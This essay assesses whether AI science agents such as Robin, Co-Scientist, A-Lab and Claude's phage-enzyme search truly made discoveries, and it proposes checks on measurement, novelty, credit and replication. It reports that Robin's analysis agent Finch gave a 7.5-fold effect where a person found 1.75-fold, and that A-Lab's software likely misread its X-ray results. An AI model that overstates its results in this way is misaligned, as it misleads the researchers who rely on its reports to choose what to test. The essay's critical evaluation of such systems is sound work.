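It is unclear whether 15 or 20 drug candidates were tested. The preprint describes five in the first round, one of them a combination of two drugs, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports ten. The preprint's list of doses contains 20 candidates, which fits ten in each round. The developers describe at least three as effective: Y-27632, ripasudil and KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cell's daily rhythm.

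The size of ripasudil's effect is also uncertain. Finch's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, but a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The person also subtracted background light, which was too faint to explain the gap. A later summary, *put the lab in the loop*, gives 1.89-fold for the agent's analysis, much closer to the human figure. Both analyses support an effect, but a laboratory choosing between drugs by effect size could have been badly misled by the 7.5-fold figure.

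Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, which Ghareeb and colleagues interpret as evidence that Robin refined its hypotheses through feedback. But they tested ripasudil at 100 micromoles per litre and Y-27632 at 20, so the difference may be due to the dose. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer treatment.

#### The follow-up experiment

After the first round, Robin also suggested RNA sequencing, which shows how active each gene is. The team sequenced RNA from cells treated with Y-27632, and Finch found that the gene ABCA1 was three times as active in these cells as in untreated ones. The gene makes a protein that pumps fats out of the cell. Ghareeb and colleagues call ABCA1 a possible new drug target.

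The abstract presents this experiment as an explanation of how ripasudil works, although the preprint describes sequencing only cells treated with Y-27632. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), keeps this wording. The two drugs may well affect the same genes because they block the same enzyme, but that is an inference.

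It is also unclear whether ABCA1 helps cause the increase in phagocytosis or only responds to it. Ghareeb and colleagues say that any treatment that makes cells engulf more material might change the same genes. The gene was already known to be important in these cells. *Impaired ABCA1/ABCG1-mediated lipid efflux in the mouse retinal pigment epithelium* (Storti, Klee and colleagues, 2019) had linked a fault in this fat pump and a related one to retinal degeneration in mice.

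#### What people did

Robin chose the mechanism, the drugs and the follow-up experiment, and Rodriques and colleagues describe the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". But people chose the disease, replaced the suggested test material, looked up the doses and did all the bench work. They also prepared the sequencing data before Finch analysed it, and Finch relied heavily on prompts written by specialists. Robin nearly always used its tools in the same order, so the developers eventually rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps.

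The *Nature* version adds tests on cells grown from human retinal stem cells, which should resemble a patient's cells more closely than an established cell line does. The paper doesn't show that ripasudil helps patients, and Nature Asia reports that the treatments need further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### Was Robin's idea obvious?

Soon after the preprint appeared, other scientists pointed out that researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, cites a 2017 review of ROCK as a drug target in retinal disease. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran that the work's value depends on whether people had already explored the strategy. He thought the developers would readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the strategy as a meaningful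 hypothesis.

FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. The earlier proposals concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, and other diseases with similar vessel growth. The dry and wet forms share early changes in the retinal cells but diverge later. The team also said it would have been very hard to reach the idea without its agents, but agreed that this was not a "move 37" moment. The phrase refers to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, told Tran it was "great" if the idea looked obvious in retrospect, because that meant people found it believable.

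FutureHouse and Kording are partly arguing about different things. FutureHouse claims that nobody had proposed the treatment before, which an earlier paper proposing it would refute. Kording questions how much the agent added. Specialists may have already thought of an unpublished idea but not had time to test it.

The preprint gives critics some support. Robin's search had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in human retinal cells that were poor at it. A specialist who had read that paper would only need to connect poor phagocytosis with dry macular degeneration and look for a ROCK inhibitor that is already safe in the eye. Other researchers have also studied ripasudil in macular degeneration. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* reports that it helped human retinal cells keep their normal shape, though that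 study was about scarring, not phagocytosis.

In a commentary described by Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento similarly says that the confirmed hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine facts already in the literature. KL001 may be more original, since Rodriques and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed its mechanism for this disease. To find out how obvious either idea was, FutureHouse could have asked several retina specialists for their own lists of 30 drugs before announcing the result. If none had listed a ROCK inhibitor, FutureHouse's reply would be much stronger.

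### Co-Scientist on leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. They then tested candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked drugs, mainly based on how each might act on pathways involved in relapse and resistance. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. Binimetinib had the most striking result, with half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomoles per litre in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. A line of non-leukaemia cells needed a much higher concentration.

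An earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib on its own did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist therefore suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients. In a later analysis of possible clinical uses, Co-Scientist recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group similar to the one in which the trial had found little benefit. The cell experiments can't show which recommendation is better.

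For a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts reviewed the list and took the top three candidates, KIRA6, nanvuranlat and leflunomide. Only KIRA6 worked well, and its effect varied greatly.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed for half the maximum effect (nanomoles per litre) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
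| Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed five to ten times as much KIRA6 as the control cells. Raising the dose enough to treat those two types would probably harm healthy cells first. The paper reports that the other two drugs had little effect on MOLM-13, but this type was also the least sensitive to KIRA6, so those drugs might have looked better on KG-1a.

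The team also tested seven drug combinations on two of the cell lines. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects. In KG-1a cells, some combinations did the same, but in others the drugs interfered with one another. This difference is a reason to test a combination on more than one kind of cell before calling it a success.

Counting only single drugs, four of eight worked, so the paper's caption about experiments verifying every hypothesis is wrong here too.

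### Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis

The liver study came closer to a controlled comparison. Co-Scientist looked for proteins that control gene activity without changing the DNA and might drive scarring. Experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses, and the agent identified drugs that act on these proteins. The laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Gottweis and colleagues report that two of the three reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved to treat a type of cancer.

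Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two of the five drugs himself, which gave the study a comparison arm, but five drugs are too few to show that either source is better. If exactly two of the five worked, both would be among the agent's three picks 30% of the time by chance alone. Even the best possible result for the agent, in which all three of its drugs worked and both of Peltz's failed, would occur by chance 10% of the time.

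### Comparing the cases

| | Chalmers system | Robin | Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Co-Scientist, liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set by people | How nutrients affect yeast under stress | A treatment for dry macular degeneration | New uses for drugs in leukaemia | Gene-controlling proteins to target in liver scarring |
| Hypotheses proposed | 1,933 | 30 drugs in the first round | 30 drugs in the list behind the first five tests | A ranked list of targets |
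| Who chose the tests | Mostly software, with a human safety check | Researchers, from the top of Robin's first list | Oncologists and other experts | Experts |
| Measurement | Growth and chemicals inside yeast | Beads engulfed by retinal cells | Survival of cancer cells | Scarring and toxicity in organoids |
| Comparison | An unrelated amino acid | The solvent without a drug | Non-leukaemia cells | Two drugs chosen by Peltz |
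| Failures | 6 of 9 | Unclear, at most 12 of 15 or 17 of 20 | 4 of 8 single drugs | 1 of 3 |
| Results returned to the system | Once, through a statistical model | Yes, before the second round | None reported | None reported |

The Chalmers study comes closest to providing a usable hit rate, because software did most of the choosing and the paper reports every outcome. Two of the first seven predictions held (29%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 71%. The rate also applies only to the highest-weighted hypotheses. The selection rule is not entirely clear either. The system was supposed to select the top hypothesis for each amino acid, but the seven tests covered only five, with arginine and glutamate each tested twice.

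Co-Scientist's four successes out of eight don't measure the agent's own hit rate, because experts helped to choose the drugs. There was also no comparison arm of randomly chosen drugs, so it is hard to say whether four is a good result. If only 5% of comparable drugs affected leukaemia cells in a dish, eight drugs picked at random would include four or more successes about once in 2,700 tries. If 30% did, it would happen about once in five tries.

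The Robin and Co-Scientist results therefore show that success is possible, but not how often to expect it. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses in the two papers as straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. The 400 drug-disease pairs are claims of the same kind, so the results are relevant to that laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an agent could explain why scarring occurs.

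### Evidence of learning from results

Of the studies discussed here, King's 2004 experiment is the clearest evidence that a system gained from choosing its own experiments, because it included a comparison with choosing them at random. Robin and the Chalmers system each used results to propose something new, so both count as closed loops, but neither project tested a version of its system that did not receive the results.

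The first round of experiments plausibly influenced Robin's proposal of ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor, because the proposal drew on the finding that another ROCK inhibitor, Y-27632, had worked. But Robin might have proposed ripasudil anyway, since it had already read about ROCK inhibitors. FutureHouse has released the code, so an evaluator could check without a laboratory by telling a second copy of Robin that Y-27632 had failed and seeing whether it still ranked ripasudil as high.

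Some closed-loop systems use measurements to find the best experimental settings without testing an explanation of why those settings work. Xu and colleagues describe ARES, which adjusts the conditions for growing carbon nanotubes until they grow at a target rate, and the Artificial Chemist, which tunes the properties of tiny light-emitting crystals. Researchers choose what to measure and what value to aim for, and the system searches for settings that achieve it. This can be very useful, and progress is easy to see because every experiment is scored on the same scale.

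Xu and colleagues distinguish results that change a system's next experiment from records strong enough to support a claim. For example, a drug laboratory might use a closed loop to find the dose that lowers collagen most. The loop would succeed even if the drug lowered collagen by poisoning the cells that make it. To support the claim that the drug slows scarring by blocking an enzyme, the laboratory would need separate experiments, such as testing whether the drug still works in cells that lack the enzyme.

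### The case for small demonstrations

A small demonstration is still a sensible place to start. Gottweis and colleagues argue that large-scale laboratory validation isn't feasible because it takes too much time and money. They describe their cell experiments as a quick biological check before more expensive work. If none of the first eight drugs had affected leukaemia cells, Google would have had good reason to improve the agent before paying for a larger trial. Drug developers similarly run small trials to look for serious problems before they run large ones to measure the benefit.

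These projects also revealed faults that no rating or benchmark would have found. Robin's analysis agent could report an effect several times larger than a person did. After only nine tests, the Chalmers team learned that feeding yeast an amino acid does not always raise its level inside the cell, which undermines an assumption behind many of the team's 1,933 hypotheses.

Small demonstrations mislead people who treat them as typical. Ghareeb and colleagues generated hypotheses for ten other diseases, and Co-Scientist proposed drugs for dozens of cancers, but the papers report laboratory tests for only a few conditions. Teams are also more likely to publish and publicise a project that found a promising drug than one that found nothing, so a reader who sees only the successful projects will expect too much from the next one.

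Even a first demonstration could include a basic comparison with drugs picked at random from a library. Robin's team grew its cells on 96-well plates, so testing ten such drugs in three wells each would have filled less than a third of one plate. If one or two of the ten had increased phagocytosis as much as ripasudil did, the discovery would have looked much less impressive.

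## Deciding whether a confirmed result is a discovery

Suppose one of the laboratory's 40 drugs passes its test, and liver cells treated with it deposit 40% less collagen than untreated cells. Before calling this a discovery, the evaluator has to find out whether the measurement was right, whether the explanation is right, whether the result is new, and whether it matters. A result can meet some of these conditions but not others, so each needs its own check.

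### Was the measurement right?

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders such as metal oxides. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database, had predicted that the targets would be stable or very nearly so.

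A-Lab runs a closed loop. Models trained on published recipes generate up to five recipes for each target material. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them and grind the product into a powder. An X-ray instrument measures the powder, and software estimates how much of it is the target. If no recipe yields more than 50% target, another algorithm infers which reactions took place along the way and proposes a new recipe.

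The X-ray step therefore determines what counts as a success. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays at particular angles, so each structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. The software proposes which compounds are in the powder. It then uses a procedure called Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the mixture until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so its developers simulated them from the predicted structures.

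Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon challenged the identifications on the social network X. He and other chemists at his university and Princeton then published a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 products, probably including two that people made afterwards by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's samples, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

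Two of their reasons were that automated refinement was not yet reliable and that the predictions ignored disorder. Two similar metals may occupy separate positions in a predicted crystal but share positions at random in the real powder, and chemists may already know the disordered version. Both versions contain the same elements and can have very similar X-ray patterns, so software that looks for the predicted version may mistake the disordered one for it.

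Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied to Palgrave in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted more data in support of the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defence of the robots but a weaker one of the claim to 41 new compounds, which has to meet the same standard whether a person or a program did the analysis. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence supported the claim that the products had the right ingredients, but that can't settle a dispute about how the atoms are arranged.

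The journal later published an *Author Correction*, dated 2026 in one library catalogue. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis.

| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive from X-rays alone | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |

When Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected their 2023 paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, they removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and removed the word from the title.

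The correction settles the novelty dispute largely in the critics' favour, but the two sides may still disagree about whether the products were identified correctly. For each of the 36 successes, Szymanski and colleagues could fit the X-ray pattern only by including the target. But they count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, and many samples contained prominent by-products. The 36 compounds are good evidence that A-Lab can work out how to make a material it has no recipe for, which is useful even if chemists already knew the material.

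#### How a bad reading spreads through a closed loop

A closed loop's reliability depends on the instrument and software that read its results, because those readings determine what it does next. A-Lab stops working on a target once the software reports a high enough yield. It also keeps a list of the reactions it has observed, 88 in this project, and skips recipes whose outcome it can infer from them. This can reduce the number of recipes to try by up to 80%. If the software misidentifies a product, A-Lab could therefore end a search too early or rule out a recipe that would have worked.

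Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target. Suppose the software reported the target in 5% of samples that did not contain it, and these errors were independent. A target that was impossible to make would have a 26% chance of at least one false success in six attempts (1 − 0.95^6).

Xu and colleagues recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. They also distinguish the conditions a system ordered from those that occurred and those the instrument recorded. If a robot delivers half the intended dose, the experiment is a poor test of the hypothesis, even if the measurement is perfect.

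For the liver drug, a measurement check could have four steps:

- Confirm from the laboratory's records that the cells received the intended dose for the intended time.
- Give the raw readings to a specialist who does not know the software's verdict or which cells received the drug.
- Run samples with known amounts of collagen through the same instrument and software, with and without the drug, to see whether the drug itself changes the reading.
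- Measure some of the same samples by a method that would not share the fault. If the first method used a dye, the second could measure hydroxyproline, an amino acid found mainly in collagen.

### Is the explanation right?

Correctly measuring a drop in collagen doesn't show what caused it. The agent may have proposed that the drug blocks an enzyme that drives scarring, but the drug could instead be poisoning the cells or acting on a different protein. Repeating the original experiment would not distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same result.

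The evaluator should list the rival explanations, including the mundane ones, and write down what each predicts for every experiment the laboratory could run. The useful experiments are those where the predictions differ.

| Experiment | The drug blocks the enzyme | The drug poisons the cells | The drug acts on another protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original test | Collagen falls | Collagen falls | Collagen falls |
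| Count the living cells | No change | Fewer cells | No change |
| Use cells whose enzyme the drug cannot bind | Collagen stays the same | Collagen falls | Collagen falls |
| Block the enzyme with an unrelated compound | Collagen falls | No information about the drug | No information about the drug |

Counting cells and using the altered enzyme would together distinguish the three explanations. The last experiment shows that the enzyme affects collagen, but not that the drug works by blocking the enzyme. Removing the enzyme would be simpler than altering it, but cells without it may make so little collagen that no drug could lower the amount much further. Cells with an altered enzyme that still works normally start from the usual collagen level.

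Bayes' rule shows how much an experiment can contribute. For two explanations A and B,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

Suppose the evaluator thinks the enzyme and the other protein are equally likely to explain the drug's effect. If the original test would succeed 95% of the time under either explanation, another success leaves the odds at 1 to 1. But suppose the effect would disappear in the altered cells 90% of the time if the enzyme explanation is right, and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the effect disappears, the odds rise to 9 to 1 in favor of the enzyme, a probability of 90%.

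The result may also fall between the two predictions. If the drug lowers collagen by 40% in ordinary cells and 15% in the altered ones, it probably acts partly through the enzyme and partly in some other way. The laboratory should report this instead of choosing the explanation whose prediction was closer.

In Robin's follow-up experiment, the gene ABCA1 became more active after treatment with Y-27632, but it is still unknown whether the gene is necessary for the drug to help cells engulf material. Researchers could test this with the same approach, by switching off ABCA1 and checking whether the drug still has this effect.

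Sometimes two mechanisms predict the same distribution of records for every experiment the laboratory can carry out. Xu and colleagues state formally that no sequence of those experiments will then distinguish them. The laboratory has to find a new kind of measurement or limit its claim to what both mechanisms share. For example, it might claim that a drug lowers collagen without killing cells, and leave open which protein is responsible.

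### Is the result new?

A-Lab's developers counted a compound as new if their own platform had not encountered it. GNoME, Google DeepMind's crystal predictor, raised a similar problem on a far larger scale. A crystal can be missing from a database because nobody has thought of it, or because nobody saw a reason to add a minor variation on a known compound.

Cheetham and Seshadri found scant evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful among GNoME's 2.2 million predictions, but they still thought the underlying computational method was promising. The 736 predicted crystals that other researchers had made independently also support the method, but only as evidence that its predictions are credible, because predicting a crystal that someone has already made does not add a new one.

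Nobody has classified a random sample of GNoME's crystals, so neither side's evidence shows what share are new or useful. Chemists could draw 200 at random and judge each against written standards. If ten met all the standards, the estimated share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. This estimate would be more informative than the total of 2.2 million crystals or a list of poor examples.

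#### What counts as the same idea

A search for earlier work needs a written definition of what counts as a match. Without one, a developer can claim novelty based on any small difference, and a critic can deny it based on any resemblance. The dispute over Robin was partly about this, since its developers compared proposals for one form of an eye disease while critics looked at the general strategy. For the liver drug, the definition could state what can still be claimed as new after each kind of earlier report is found.

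| What the searchers find | What the laboratory can still claim |
|---|---|
| An experiment showing that this drug reduces liver scarring | It repeated a known result |
| A proposal to try this drug, with no experiment | It ran the first test |
| A similar drug that reduces liver scarring | It found another drug for a known approach |
| An experiment showing that this drug reduces lung scarring | It extended a known effect to the liver |
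| One paper linking the drug to the enzyme, and another linking the enzyme to scarring | It connected published facts and tested the connection |

#### Who should search, and where

At least two people who did not build the agent should search separately for earlier work. One should know the disease, and another should know how to search medical literature, as a medical librarian does. They should look for the drug under its chemical name, its brand names and the code number its maker used during development. Besides papers, they should check patents, trial registries, conference abstracts and doctoral theses, and follow citations forwards and backwards from the closest matches. They should also ask several active researchers in the field, in confidence, whether they know of unpublished work.

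With two independent searches, the evaluator can estimate how much both missed. If one person finds a relevant reports, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is

ab / c

Suppose the searchers find 12 and 10 reports, with eight in common. The estimated total is 15, and together they have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. If only four were in common, the estimated total would be 30, and they would have found 18 of them. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. Two people using the same database will tend to miss the same reports, which makes the estimate too low.

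An agent's own search isn't enough to establish that a result is new, partly because the agent is likely to search in the same terms it used to write the hypothesis and can miss an older paper with different vocabulary. A second agent built on the same model may repeat the mistake. The model may also have learned the idea from its training data without being able to identify the source, and no agent can search work that researchers have kept private. Ding and colleagues found that developers described how they had verified novelty for only 38% of the 24 systems they examined, though the two coders agreed less often on this item than on whether code was available.

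A search can establish that the searchers found no earlier report in the sources they checked by a given date. The laboratory should publish the search terms and the closest matches, so that others can judge how the result differs from earlier work. A full search for all 400 pairs would be wasteful, so a quick search can remove obvious duplicates before testing, and the full search can wait until a drug has passed a repeat test.

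### Anthropic's viral enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude agents had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The announcement, which also introduced the company's new life sciences laboratory, led to a public argument about whether the finding was new, how important it was and who deserved credit for it.

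The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene lies beside a partner gene and an array, a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call such systems array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART). The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that also contains an array of repeats and that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

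In the search described in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent planned and did each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks. In 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, the agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

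ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, the agent then counted the repeats, looked for similar known systems, and checked published papers before reporting ART. Yoon and colleagues argue that a conventional search program would have missed the pattern because such programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance.

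The laboratory evidence is narrower than the comparison with CRISPR might suggest. Anthropic's scientists found that cells copy the array into distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array is active. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme works, that it acts on these RNAs, or what the system does for the phage, and nobody has shown that the system can edit genes.

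To find out what ART does, researchers could disable the enzyme, the partner gene and the array one at a time and see how each change affects infection. If a change impairs infection only in certain bacteria, ART may help the phage overcome a defence in those bacteria. This would be the same kind of experiment as altering the enzyme in the liver cells.

#### Earlier work on the same enzymes

According to Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who works in computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, his team had spent four years studying the same enzymes without publishing. He told the New York Times that they had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that many in the field knew about these systems.

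Mestre's team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

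Whether Claude was first and whether it worked independently are separate questions. If Mestre's account is right and nothing leaked, the agents independently found a pattern that specialists had considered worth years of study. That would be good evidence of their ability, though the finding would not be new to everyone. If his drafts reached the model, the result would be weak evidence of either novelty or ability.

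An outside group could investigate leakage by giving the same instructions and database to another company's model that had no access to Mestre's drafts or Anthropic's announcement. If that model also picked out the repeats, leakage would not be needed to explain Claude's success. Mestre could also let a neutral reviewer compare his dated drafts with Anthropic's paper, since outsiders cannot yet check how closely the two match.

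### Does the result matter?

Importance is partly a matter of judgement, but an evaluator can make it more specific by asking what someone would do differently because of the result. A doctor might prescribe another drug, or a biologist might abandon a theory. For the liver drug, the evaluator should compare the effect with that of the best existing treatment and check whether patients could tolerate the dose that worked in cells. If they couldn't, the result might still reveal a useful target for other drugs.

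ART has not yet changed what anyone can do. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, called it "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation. Lucas Harrington, a biologist, argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Both views can be right, since a finding can be a good lead without being an important discovery.

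Anthropic points out that CRISPR began as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. This is a good reason not to dismiss ART, but it is weak evidence that ART will matter, because people tend to forget the unusual repeats that led nowhere. An evaluator can record a dated judgement and say what would change it. For ART, that might be evidence that the short RNAs direct the enzyme to particular sequences.

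### Can an AI be the discoverer?

The case for crediting Claude is that it noticed something its instructions had not described, recognised that it was unusual and investigated it. A student who did this would expect credit. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted by Recul, considers the shift real because the agent started from a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. He adds that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

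Others see the agents as tools. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said they were very good at "grunt work" when experts directed them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. In an MIT Technology Review article summarised by Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), James O'Donnell objects to companies presenting AI as a discoverer instead of a tool like a microscope. He accepts that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. But he argues that once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, they can only judge the result a breakthrough or a failure.

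Comparing the agents to a microscope understates what they did, because a microscope doesn't choose which part of a slide to examine. Saying they "autonomously discovered" the system goes too far, since people were involved before and after the search. Anthropic's own descriptions differ. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement describes the scientists' involvement as limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while the technical report describes a second phase in which they also directed the analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

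It is more informative to list who did each job.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Chose the enzyme family and the database | Anthropic's scientists |
| Searched the database and noticed the repeats | Claude agents |
| Reviewed the 19 reports | Anthropic's scientists |
| Analysed ART further | Claude wrote and ran the code, under the scientists' direction |
| Ran the laboratory tests | Anthropic's scientists |
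| Worked out what ART does | Nobody yet |

On this evidence, Claude deserves credit for noticing the pattern, provided that nothing leaked. Credit for a discovery also brings responsibility for answering questions, correcting mistakes and, if necessary, withdrawing the claim. An agent can help with the corrections, but journals and other scientists still need a person or institution to hold to account. A paper that lists who did each job can describe the agent's contribution in full without making the agent responsible for the claim.

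### Independent replication

A replication tests whether the effect depends on something specific to the first laboratory. A second laboratory with no stake in the result should follow the written procedure, using its own staff and instruments, and cells from a different donor. It should set the criterion for success in advance and agree to publish whatever it finds. Reanalysing the original data is useful but isn't replication. Szymanski and colleagues rechecked A-Lab's X-ray patterns, for example, but a replication would require another laboratory to make the powders again.

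The second laboratory should expect a smaller effect than the first one reported, because the best result among 40 drugs is usually partly luck. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect relative to the normal variation between samples. If six dishes per group were enough to detect a 40% fall in collagen, detecting a 20% fall would take about 24. A replication with six dishes per group could easily fail even if the drug works.

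If a well-designed replication fails, the two laboratories can exchange cells and drug samples. If the drug then works in both laboratories with the first laboratory's cells but in neither with the second's, the effect depends on the cells, and the original claim was too broad. If each laboratory still gets its original result regardless of whose materials it uses, the difference is more likely to come from the procedure or the measurement.

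### A graded vocabulary for claims

People use words such as "validated", "confirmed" and "discovered" for anything from one positive test to years of work by many groups. With five narrower terms, readers could tell where a claim falls in that range.

| Term | Minimum evidence | For the liver drug |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A specific prediction that could fail | The agent predicts that the drug will lower collagen |
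| Supported | Existing data fit the prediction, and the analysis accounts for how many others the agent tried | Patients who took the drug had less scarring |
| Observed | One valid laboratory test gave the predicted result | Collagen fell in treated cells |
| Repeated | The same laboratory got the result again with new materials, and a second method agreed | Collagen fell in a new batch of cells, according to both the dye and the hydroxyproline measurement |
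| Replicated | An independent laboratory got the result | A laboratory elsewhere found the same fall in its own cells |

The terms apply to individual claims, not whole projects. The claim that ART arrays produce short RNAs is "observed", but the claim that ART works like CRISPR is at most "proposed", because nobody has tested what the RNAs do. A-Lab's 36 compounds are "observed", and people have rechecked the readings. An effect can be "replicated" while its explanation is only "proposed", so a press release about the liver drug should state the two separately.

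Novelty and importance don't belong on this scale, because further experiments make a claim more credible but not newer. A laboratory could report its result as "The drug's effect on collagen is replicated. The enzyme's role is proposed. Two searchers found no earlier report by 1 December 2026. Nobody has tested the drug in patients with liver scarring."
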